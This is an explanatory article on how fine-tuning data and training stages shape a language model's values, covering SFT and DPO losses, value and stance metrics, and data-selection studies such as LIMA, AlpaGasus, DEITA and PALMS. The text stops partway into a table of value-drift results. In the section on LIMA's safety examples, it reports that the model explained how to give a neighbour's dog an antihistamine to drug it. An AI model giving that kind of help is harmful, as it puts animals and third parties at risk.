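# How the choice of fine-tuning data shapes a language model's values

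## What does it mean to curate fine-tuning data, and how are a model's values measured?

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a passage of text. Developers first train it on very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't consistently answer a user. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples until it behaves as an assistant. Data curation means choosing, writing, filtering, rewriting or labelling those examples.

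Curators mostly want an assistant that is helpful, accurate and safe. But people also ask assistants whether their town should ban cars, or whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. Facts alone do not settle such questions, and a model's answers tend to favour some things over others. Researchers who study a model's values are studying this tendency, which does not require a theory of what, if anything, the model experiences.

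### From base model to assistant

In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is plausible text. A fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The developer takes a prompt and a response, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to give that response. Suppose the prompt is "Should our town ban cars from its centre?" and someone has written this response: "It depends on the town. A ban cuts noise and pollution, but some shops may lose trade, so a short trial could help you decide." The example teaches the model to answer in a helpful format. It also teaches the model to treat car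 bans cautiously, whether or not the writer intended that.

Training minimises this quantity, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its response, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset and $\theta$ the model's weights. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole response given the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the responses become more likely. Models produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum with one term per token. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of that sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. The formula counts a one-sided answer as much as a fair one of the same length, so whoever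 assembles the dataset has to make any distinction between good and bad responses.

Preference optimisation trains a model on a dataset of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for the one that someone preferred. For the car question, one response might be "Yes. Clean air matters more than easy parking." and the other "No. People should decide for themselves how they travel." If an annotator picks the first, training raises its probability relative to the second.

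The older way of doing this goes through a reward model, a second model that gives a prompt and response a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability, so adding ten to every score does not change the probability. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

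Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and builds the score from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

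The preferred response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected response is $y_l$ (the loser). The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally taken after SFT. Each fraction therefore compares a response's current probability with its probability before this stage. $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

At the start, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the logarithms differ by 1.39. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.14, so $\sigma$ rises to 0.53 and the loss drops to 0.63. With a larger $\beta$, the same drop would take a smaller departure from the reference model, which is why larger values tend to keep the model closer to it. The loss can also fall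 while *both* responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. For these methods, the curator supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers rather than responses to imitate. A question about car bans has no answer that such a program could check, so the score has to come from a reward model or from another model that applies written criteria.

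The amount of data at each stage varies widely. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) began with roughly 10,000 SFT examples, while the openly documented Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. Several developers now train separate specialist models after a shared SFT stage and merge their skills into one final model.

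### Where the curator decides

Much of what a preference dataset can teach depends on choices that come before anyone labels anything. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of such a dataset as a product of three probabilities. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the candidate responses and $c$ for the label, it reads:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, c) = \Pr(x)\cdot \Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot \Pr(c \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

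The first factor is the choice of prompts. A developer who collects only programming questions teaches the model nothing directly about immigration, and one who filters out political prompts omits such topics on purpose.

The second factor is the candidate responses, which language models usually write. The developer decides which models write them, how much randomness to allow, and whether to ask for answers that differ in outlook. These choices limit what annotators can express. If both candidates oppose the car ban, an annotator who supports it can't show that, and the label will reflect tone, length, or some other difference. The value gap is how much the preferred and rejected responses in a dataset differ in the values they express. When it is close to zero, the labels carry almost no information about values, however carefully the annotators worked.

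The next step is to label the data. Someone recruits annotators and writes their guidelines, or has a model do the labeling. Swapping the label in the invented car-ban pair reverses what a model learns from it without changing any of the text.

An SFT dataset involves only the first two factors, with one response per prompt. If a curator has a model grade the examples and keeps only those that score highly, this reintroduces something like the third factor, because the grader's preferences determine which responses are kept.

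### Scoring stances

To see what any of these choices did to a model, researchers need a measure. A common one starts from the stance, the position that one answer takes on a topic: support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define a model's value on a topic $T$ as its average stance, and estimate the weight of each stance $s$ from a sample of answers:

$$V_s(T) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(s \mid q_i, a_{ij})$$

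The model answers each of $n$ questions on the topic $k$ times, because its answers to the same question may vary. The formula averages $P(s \mid q_i, a_{ij})$ over all the answers, where $a_{ij}$ is the model's $j$-th answer to question $q_i$ and $P(s \mid q_i, a_{ij})$ is the probability that this answer takes stance $s$ on the topic.

The stance probabilities usually come from a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Researchers write the judge's instructions and check a sample of its verdicts against human readings. The instructions have to make fine distinctions. For example, *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) instructs the judge to distinguish explaining a position from endorsing it, and not to guess at the assistant's true belief.

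Take "banning cars from town centres" as the topic, with two questions and two answers to each. All the numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should our town close its centre to cars? | first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| | second | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Is it unfair to keep drivers out of the centre? | first | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| | second | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
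| **Average** | | **0.45** | **0.425** | **0.125** |

The last row is the model's stance distribution. It leans towards the ban, with nearly as much weight on neutral. A plain "yes" to the second question would count as opposition, so the judge has to score each answer by its stance on the topic, not by whether it agrees with the question. The average also doesn't distinguish between a model that argues passionately for the ban half the time and against it the other half, and a model whose every answer the judge rates as equally likely to be support or opposition. Both get 0.5 support and 0.5 oppose.

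Some studies compare a model with particular groups of people instead. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, and counts how often the model's answer matches each majority. If the model matches the first group 60 times and the second 40 times, its agreement score with the first group is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6. Answers that match neither majority are not counted. The score therefore shows how the model's matches are split between the two groups, but gives little information about how well the model represents either.

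### Ranking values against each other

A stance distribution covers one topic at a time. To learn whether a model generally puts one value above another, such as privacy above efficiency, researchers make it choose between them. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, give models dilemmas with two possible actions and note which values support each. In one, an AI system learns that another has exaggerated the performance of an experimental medicine, and terminally ill children will die without the medicine. If the model chooses to report the truth, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection.

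The simplest summary is a winning rate. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) computes it for each pair of values, as the share of the dilemmas containing both in which the model prefers the first. To place many values on one scale, researchers can reuse the Bradley-Terry model, this time with a score $s_i$ for each value:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Suppose privacy beats efficiency in 80 of 100 contests. The odds are 4 to 1, so their scores differ by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If efficiency beats creativity in 75 of 100, their scores differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Adding the two gaps predicts that privacy would beat creativity at odds of 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time, even if the two were never compared directly. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) applies the method to household robots choosing among several actions, and counts the value behind the chosen action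 as beating the values behind all the others. Chiu and colleagues use Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which normally use the same kind of curve and are updated after each contest.

Scoring values on a single scale assumes that the model's preferences are consistent. If a model favours privacy over efficiency, efficiency over creativity and creativity over privacy, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. The scores also show only which values the model tends to prioritise over others, so a model that holds every value strongly could have the same ranking as one that holds them all weakly.

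### What these measures miss

Two residents may both oppose the car ban, one because wheelchair users need to park near the shops and the other because they object to the council telling people how to travel. Their stance scores are identical. If the council exempts disabled drivers, the first resident may come to support the ban, but the second will still oppose it. Two models can likewise agree for different reasons, and their stance scores would not show where they will later diverge.

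Value rankings are meant to capture the reasons for a model's choices, but someone has to decide which values each action reflects. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma about whether a woman named Emma should publicly disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love. A model that recommends disclosure is credited with all six values, even if its answer argued only from honesty.

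Refusals cause a different problem. Suppose a model supports the ban in 40 answers out of 100 and declines to discuss it in the other 60. If the judge labels refusals as neutral, this model looks the same as one that supports the ban 40 times and weighs both sides 60 times. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) scores whether a system takes a position separately from which position it takes. But it counts any answer without a position as a refusal, so it would also group the two models together, labeling the 60 answers as refusals instead of neutral. The audit also randomly assigns political identities to simulated users, because an average over anonymous prompts cannot show whether the answer depends on who is asking.

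Some methods look for patterns that researchers did not think to score. An activation direction is a direction in a model's internal numerical state corresponding to a concept such as refusal. Researchers can find one by averaging the state over texts that show the concept and subtracting the average over texts that do not. They can then measure how far the state lies along that direction, or shift it further along and see how the model's answers change.

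A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a long list of numbers representing a text and rebuilds the list from a few active features. People can often name a feature by reading the texts where it is strongest. Movva and colleagues train theirs on the difference between the two responses in a preference pair, so each feature represents a contrast, such as one response using emojis and the other not. A name based on a handful of examples may be wrong, so they keep only names that also fit pairs they did not use for naming.

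## Do small curated datasets produce better models than large ones?

Researchers who study how much fine-tuning data a model needs rarely measure its stances or how it ranks values. They usually have a person or another model compare two models' answers and pick the better one. By that standard, a few thousand well-chosen examples have often matched or beaten datasets many times larger. Small datasets do less well on tests with fixed answers, such as maths problems. Many methods of choosing examples are also no better than picking the same number at random.

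### LIMA's thousand examples

In the best-known experiment, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 prompt-response pairs. They used SFT alone, with no preference data. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the responses to all sound like the same helpful assistant, and they filtered the web material accordingly.

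"Less Is More for Alignment" compared its model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. Crowd workers saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or called it a tie. They judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA matched or beat Anthropic's Claude in 46% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

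Those four models are long obsolete, and they differed from LIMA in much more than their fine-tuning data. The fifth comparison is more informative today because LIMA and the other model started from the same weights and differed only in their fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues trained the other model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with responses written by DaVinci003, and the crowd workers tended to prefer LIMA. One weakness is that members of the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. A separate group of colleagues wrote training prompts, but the two groups had been in contact, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this left some shared assumptions in the data.

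"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested what made its small dataset work by training a smaller LLaMA model, with 7 billion weights, on several variants of the data. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the resulting models' answers from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity.** 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, gave significantly better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The two sites differ in other ways too, so diversity may not explain the entire gap.
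- **Quality.** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored about half a point higher than 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold made no visible difference.

The last result shows only that adding more answers of the same kind, from the same site, did not raise the helpfulness grades ChatGPT gave. Adding a new kind of example had a large effect. The original 1,000 examples included no conversations with more than one exchange. When Zhou and colleagues added 30, the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

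### Thirteen safety examples

A few examples of refusing might change what a model refuses, if 30 conversations can change how it converses. LIMA's training data included 13 prompts that were to some degree toxic or malicious. Zhou and colleagues wrote responses that declined all or part of each request and explained why.

The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts (80%). It responded safely to 18 of the 20 prompts without malicious intent, but to only 6 of the 10 with it.

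The model did worst when the harm was implicit. One user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and proposed slipping something into its food that would "look natural". The model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. But when another user wanted help breaking up a colleague's relationship, the model refused, called the plan unethical and suggested looking for love elsewhere.

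It is hard to tell how much of this came from the 13 examples, because Zhou and colleagues report no matching test of a model trained without them, and the base model had already been trained on a lot of text in which people decline to help with bad plans. The test also included only ten malicious prompts, and a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 83%.

The overall comparison can reveal little about how the model handles sensitive prompts, because only 30 of the 300 test prompts were sensitive. If the team had left out the 13 examples, the crowd workers' verdict would probably have been much the same.

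### Letting a model or a simple rule choose

Curating examples by hand is slow, so other researchers tried to automate it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of the response in each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) that scored at least 4.5, then trained LLaMA models on the full and filtered datasets with identical settings. GPT-4 preferred the answers from the model trained on the filtered data on all four test sets. It also preferred them to answers from a model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples. When three people compared answers to 160 prompts, the filtered-data model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

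Other results from the same experiments support a more modest conclusion than "less is more". Training on 9,000 filtered examples worked better than training on 6,000, which worked better than training on 3,000. Matching the full dataset took about 6,000. The models trained on filtered data also did slightly worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The smaller model scored 38.8%, against 40.9% with all the data, and the larger one scored 46.1%, against 47.9%. On three other benchmarks, the models trained on filtered data led by less than one point.

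Selecting examples by length, a much cruder rule, also worked. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared it with the same model trained on LIMA's hand-picked data. GPT-4 rated the model trained on long examples higher in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA-trained model higher in 28.3%. The long examples also beat the 1,000 with the highest ChatGPT scores, a stricter selection than the 9,229 that Chen and colleagues used. They did not beat LIMA's data with Llama-2-13B, one of two other base models tested.

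Model judges often favour long answers, which could have affected this result. But the two models in the LIMA comparison wrote answers of similar length, so a simple length bias is an unlikely explanation. Zhao and colleagues also asked people to compare answers from the long-example model and one trained on all of Alpaca, ignoring length. They preferred the long-example model in 71% of 425 judgements.

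ChatGPT had given most of these long examples only 3.5 for accuracy, so the AlpaGasus filter would have discarded them. Both rules produced better models than the full dataset did, even though they pick almost entirely different examples, so it is unlikely that either rule left only bad data behind.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combined several criteria in a method called DEITA. They started with 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times, making it more complex each time. ChatGPT then scored all six versions side by side, because it tended to give almost everything similar scores when scoring examples one at a time. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to predict these scores for any prompt, and trained another in the same way to predict the quality of a response. DEITA picks high-scoring examples but skips any that are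 too similar to those already chosen.

DEITA selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, and a model fine-tuned on them scored 7.22 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. The model matched or beat the leading open models of the time, which had trained on more than ten times as much data.

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) generated new examples instead of selecting existing ones. They had GPT-4o play specialists in fields such as medicine and law, write difficult questions, and answer each one several times. They used a reward model to choose the best answer to each question. They then trained the base model Llama-3-8B on 30,000 of these examples and compared it with the assistant version that Meta had trained on more than 10 million.

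| Test | PiKa | Meta's version |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length) | 32.8% | 28.4% |
| Arena-Hard (wins against an older GPT-4) | 33.5% | 24.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 62.9% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 52.8% | 71.7% |

PiKa did better on the first two tests, which use a model judge, and worse on the other two, which have fixed answers. Yin and colleagues attribute the maths gap to the small share of maths questions in their data.

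The difficulty of the prompts seems to have mattered more than their number. With 10,000 examples, the AlpacaEval score rose from 21.9% for the easiest prompts to 31.0% for the hardest. Going from 10,000 hard examples to 30,000 added less than two points. GPT-4o wrote the training answers and was also the main judge, which could have biased the scores in PiKa's favour, but PiKa stayed ahead when GPT-5 was the judge.

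### Comparisons with random selection

A small curated dataset can beat a large one because its examples may have been well chosen or because the large dataset may have been bigger than necessary. Comparing the curated dataset with a random sample of the same size distinguishes these explanations, and drawing the sample takes almost no effort.

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison for each of their criteria, training LLaMA 13B on 6,000 examples each time. In the 300,000-example pool, random selection scored 5.84 on MT-Bench, while selecting by their complexity and quality scores gave 6.27 and 6.19. Selecting by accuracy ratings requested directly from ChatGPT, as Chen and colleagues had done, gave 5.61, worse than random. However, Liu's team had only 50,000 of the examples rated, to save money. The gains over random selection were larger in a second pool with more poor examples. There,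 random selection scored 4.93, while selecting by complexity gave 5.57 and by quality 5.67. Picking the longest responses did nearly as well as selecting by quality, at 5.65.

These advantages often disappear under other conditions. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested four selection methods in more than 60 configurations, varying the source dataset and the number of examples. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random samples. Another method, Cherry, selects examples whose responses are hard for a model to predict even given the prompt. When the examples came from Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, Cherry was the best of the four methods with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000.

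The results also depended on the benchmark. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which response follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat training on every subset, whether selected or random.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that none of the methods had picked. These did worse than the other samples in most tests. So the methods seem to find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample usually contains enough useful examples to compete.

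Selection also has to justify its cost. Diddee and Ippolito estimated what each method would cost in US dollars, and compared this with simply training on the whole dataset:

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | DEITA | Cherry | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000 examples) | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | 21.46 | 57.20 | 188.20 | 28.60 |
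| Evol-Instruct (about 200,000) | 50.00 | 130.00 | 427.00 | 216.00 |

The first three columns cover selection only, and the developer still has to train on the chosen examples. DEITA, the one method that reliably beat random samples, took less compute than full training only for the largest dataset. Picking the longest responses took almost no compute.

### Selecting from millions of examples

Developers of widely used models choose from much larger pools than these. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine data selection methods on pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million examples, using Llama 2 7B. The table gives average scores across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, reading, coding and chat. In the first two columns, each method chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test. In the last column, each method chose one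 set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Text similarity (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Text similarity (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
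| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Cherry's difficulty score | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

Only RDS+ clearly beat balanced random selection in all three settings. It runs every example through a language model, normally the one about to be trained, and averages the model's internal activations into a single list of numbers. It does the same for sample questions for the target tests, of which it needs a few dozen to a few hundred, and picks the examples whose lists are closest to theirs. GTR works similarly with a separate model, but beat random selection only with the larger pool. LESS, which relies on influence estimates, did well on the small pool but needed too much compute to run on the large one.

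RDS+ has an advantage over DEITA and AlpaGasus because it starts with examples of what the model will have to do. Diddee and Ippolito had suggested that selection is more useful with a definite target than for general helpfulness. But selecting for one target can make the model worse at other tasks. In a later experiment with a different pool and Llama 3.1 8B, Ivison and colleagues replaced the sample questions with prompts from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. The model's chat score on AlpacaEval rose from 80.2 to 84.5, but its average over all seven tests fell from 76.1 to 67.3.

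RDS+ is expensive when the final dataset is small. Ivison and colleagues estimate that reading a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per model weight, and training on it takes about 6. They train on each chosen example twice. If all examples are equally long, the costs in comparable units are:

$$\text{scoring 5.8 million examples: } 5{,}800{,}000 \times 2 = 11{,}600{,}000$$

$$\text{training on 10,000 examples: } 10{,}000 \times 2 \times 6 = 120{,}000$$

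Choosing the data therefore takes almost 100 times as much computation as training on it. With 326,000 chosen examples, training takes about 3.9 million units of computation and scoring takes three times as much. Ivison and colleagues found that at roughly this size, RDS+ began to beat a larger random sample that used the same total computation. It also matched training on the entire pool, and with more than a million chosen examples it did better.

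Human curation did not always produce the best scores either. In the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, each method chose 939,000 examples from the data that Tülu 3's developers had considered. Across seven tests, RDS+ averaged 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7, and the developers' own mixture 73.3. But none of the tests measured safety, which is part of what such mixtures are meant to teach. A model trained on a random sample could match one trained on the official mixture on all seven tests and still refuse different requests.

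Perplexity, which appears twice in the table, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It did badly as a rule for choosing individual examples, and Liu and colleagues found the same. They noticed that examples with high perplexity tend to have very short responses. Perplexity may be more useful for comparing whole datasets. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models and found that perplexity consistently predicted how well the training worked, often better than the similarity between the training data and the test did. They also found that some kinds of data help with a given task whatever the base model, while the effect of others varies a lot between base models. A selection rule that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

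### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why 1,000 examples might be enough. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which of the styles and formats it has already encountered to use with people. If this is right, a small number of examples is enough because they only have to demonstrate the style.

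Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on tasks with checkable answers, including maths, coding and questions that require several steps of reasoning. They fine-tuned models from three families on increasing amounts of data for each task, up to 15,000 examples. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

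$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as much data would multiply the score by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. Each further tenfold increase in data would multiply the score by the same factor, whereas in LIMA's quantity experiment the score levelled off.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept decreasing all the way to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for maths. The total number of mistakes followed the reasoning mistakes more closely than the formatting ones.

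Another of their experiments casts doubt on much of the evidence for small datasets. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems with worked solutions. On the GSM8K maths test, the LIMA copy answered 14.7% of the questions correctly and the maths copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using the LIMA study's judging instructions, it rated the LIMA copy's better 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's better 0.24% of the time.

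A model judge overwhelmingly preferred a model that was wrong on about 85% of the questions, apparently because its answers read more like a chatbot's. But on questions with several reasoning steps, the judge favoured the specially trained copy, which was also more accurate. Still, a win rate can clearly reflect presentation much more than substance, and win rates are the main evidence for LIMA, AlpaGasus, the longest-response rule and PiKa.

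Whether these results refute the hypothesis depends on what counts as an ability. A defender could reply that the base model could already do the maths in some sense, and that more examples only made it do so reliably. The results partly fit that reading, since better base models stayed ahead at every amount of data and larger ones gained more from additional examples. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", but allow that the models may have learned either to reason better or to apply reasoning they already had.

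The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much a model has learned from fine-tuning. LIMA's wikiHow responses average 1,811 tokens, and those from its collection of language tasks average 92. One way to make the hypothesis more precise is to compare the lengths of two programs for a given task. The first is the shortest program that reaches a target score. The second is the shortest that reaches the same score when it can use the base model. The base model doesn't count towards the second program's length, but any fine-tuning data or changes to the weights do. The hypothesis holds for that task to the extent that the second program is much shorter. By this definition, fine-tuning can be superficial for conversation and less so for maths.

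It is unclear where values fall on this scale. A model might learn from a handful of examples to answer moral questions with "it depends on the person", since that is close to a matter of style. But a model has to infer what a request is for to recognise that the man whose neighbour's dog keeps barking is planning to drug it, and LIMA's 13 examples were not enough to teach that.

### Eighty answers written to express values

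Apart from LIMA's 30 sensitive prompts, none of the experiments so far tested anything close to values; they measured helpfulness, overall preference or correct answers. An earlier OpenAI study, Solaiman and Dennison's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), set out to change a model's values with a small dataset. It used versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights.

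The researchers first wrote down the positions the model should take on eight sensitive subjects. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. On politics, it should be nonpartisan except where human rights or the law are at stake. The researchers based these positions on US law and international human rights law, and did not present them as universal.

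Solaiman and Dennison's dataset consisted of 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy, and only ten covered subjects on which the models had done badly. A professional writer wrote the answers because a first set, written by one of the researchers, had led to poorer writing and more biased output. The researchers also fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia that were not selected for any point of view.

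They tested the models on 40 new questions, five for each subject. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model it came from. These are the average ratings for the largest model:

| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
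| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

When asked who the most beautiful person is, the original model gave a description of an old man with grandchildren who is "healthy, wealthy and wise". The fine-tuned model's answer was that it depends on who you ask. The fine-tuned models also had lower automatic toxicity scores than the originals, with the control models in between. The effects were largest in the largest models. The largest model lost little ability. Its score stayed within one percentage point of the original on 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, and never fell by much more than two.

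The training set contained nothing similar to 34 of the 40 test questions, so the model was not just repeating what it had seen. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that it was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed the positions they wanted. They added that the same method could in theory bring out nearly any position. Their explanation is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which LIMA proposed two years later, but applied to values.

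The change was uneven, however. Ratings on terrorism barely moved. When the researchers had models complete phrases about religious groups, the most characteristic word for Muslims in two of the smaller fine-tuned models still referred to terrorism. Ratings improved most on human characteristics, where one of the training questions, "What makes a person beautiful?", nearly matched a test question.

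PALMS provides only indirect evidence that a few dozen examples can set a model's values, though it is often cited for that claim. In preliminary tests, results levelled off at around 60 examples. Those tests measured punctuation, response length and whether the model answered the question, so they show how quickly it learned the format rather than how many examples it needs to adopt a position.

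The same problem affects the ratings. GPT-3 was a base model, and some of its answers rambled or drifted into stories. Fine-tuning on 80 clear, neutral answers taught it to respond like an encyclopedia, which would have raised its score on several of the positions whatever values the answers expressed. The control passages were well written but were not answers to questions, so they could not teach this style. Fine-tuning on another 80 answers in the same format, but taking the opposite positions, would separate the effect of the values from the effect of the style. Solaiman and Dennison proposed this comparison for later research.

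## Which datasets and training stages set a model's values?

Solaiman and Dennison wrote their 80 answers to change a model's values. Most fine-tuning data has another purpose, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, and any values it teaches the model are a side effect. Researchers can look for that side effect by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and asking each copy the same questions.

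Bhatia and colleagues did this with four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. Their questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. They turned statements into questions, removed purely factual questions, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each checkpoint answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o classified the stance of every answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement.

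They describe each change with two numbers. The drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability on a topic $T$ over one stage of training:

$$M_s(T) = V_s^{\text{end}}(T) - V_s^{\text{start}}(T)$$

If a model's support for immigration goes from 0.40 to 0.55, the drift magnitude for support is +0.15, and the other two stances must fall by a combined 0.15. Drift time is the share of the stage's training steps taken before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

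### Two datasets, two sets of stances

The team fine-tuned each base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and separately on Alpaca, the synthetic dataset that several of the selection experiments used. Nobody designed either one to teach opinions. These are the changes in Llama 3 3B:

| Topic | WildChat: support | neutral | oppose | Alpaca: support | neutral | oppose |
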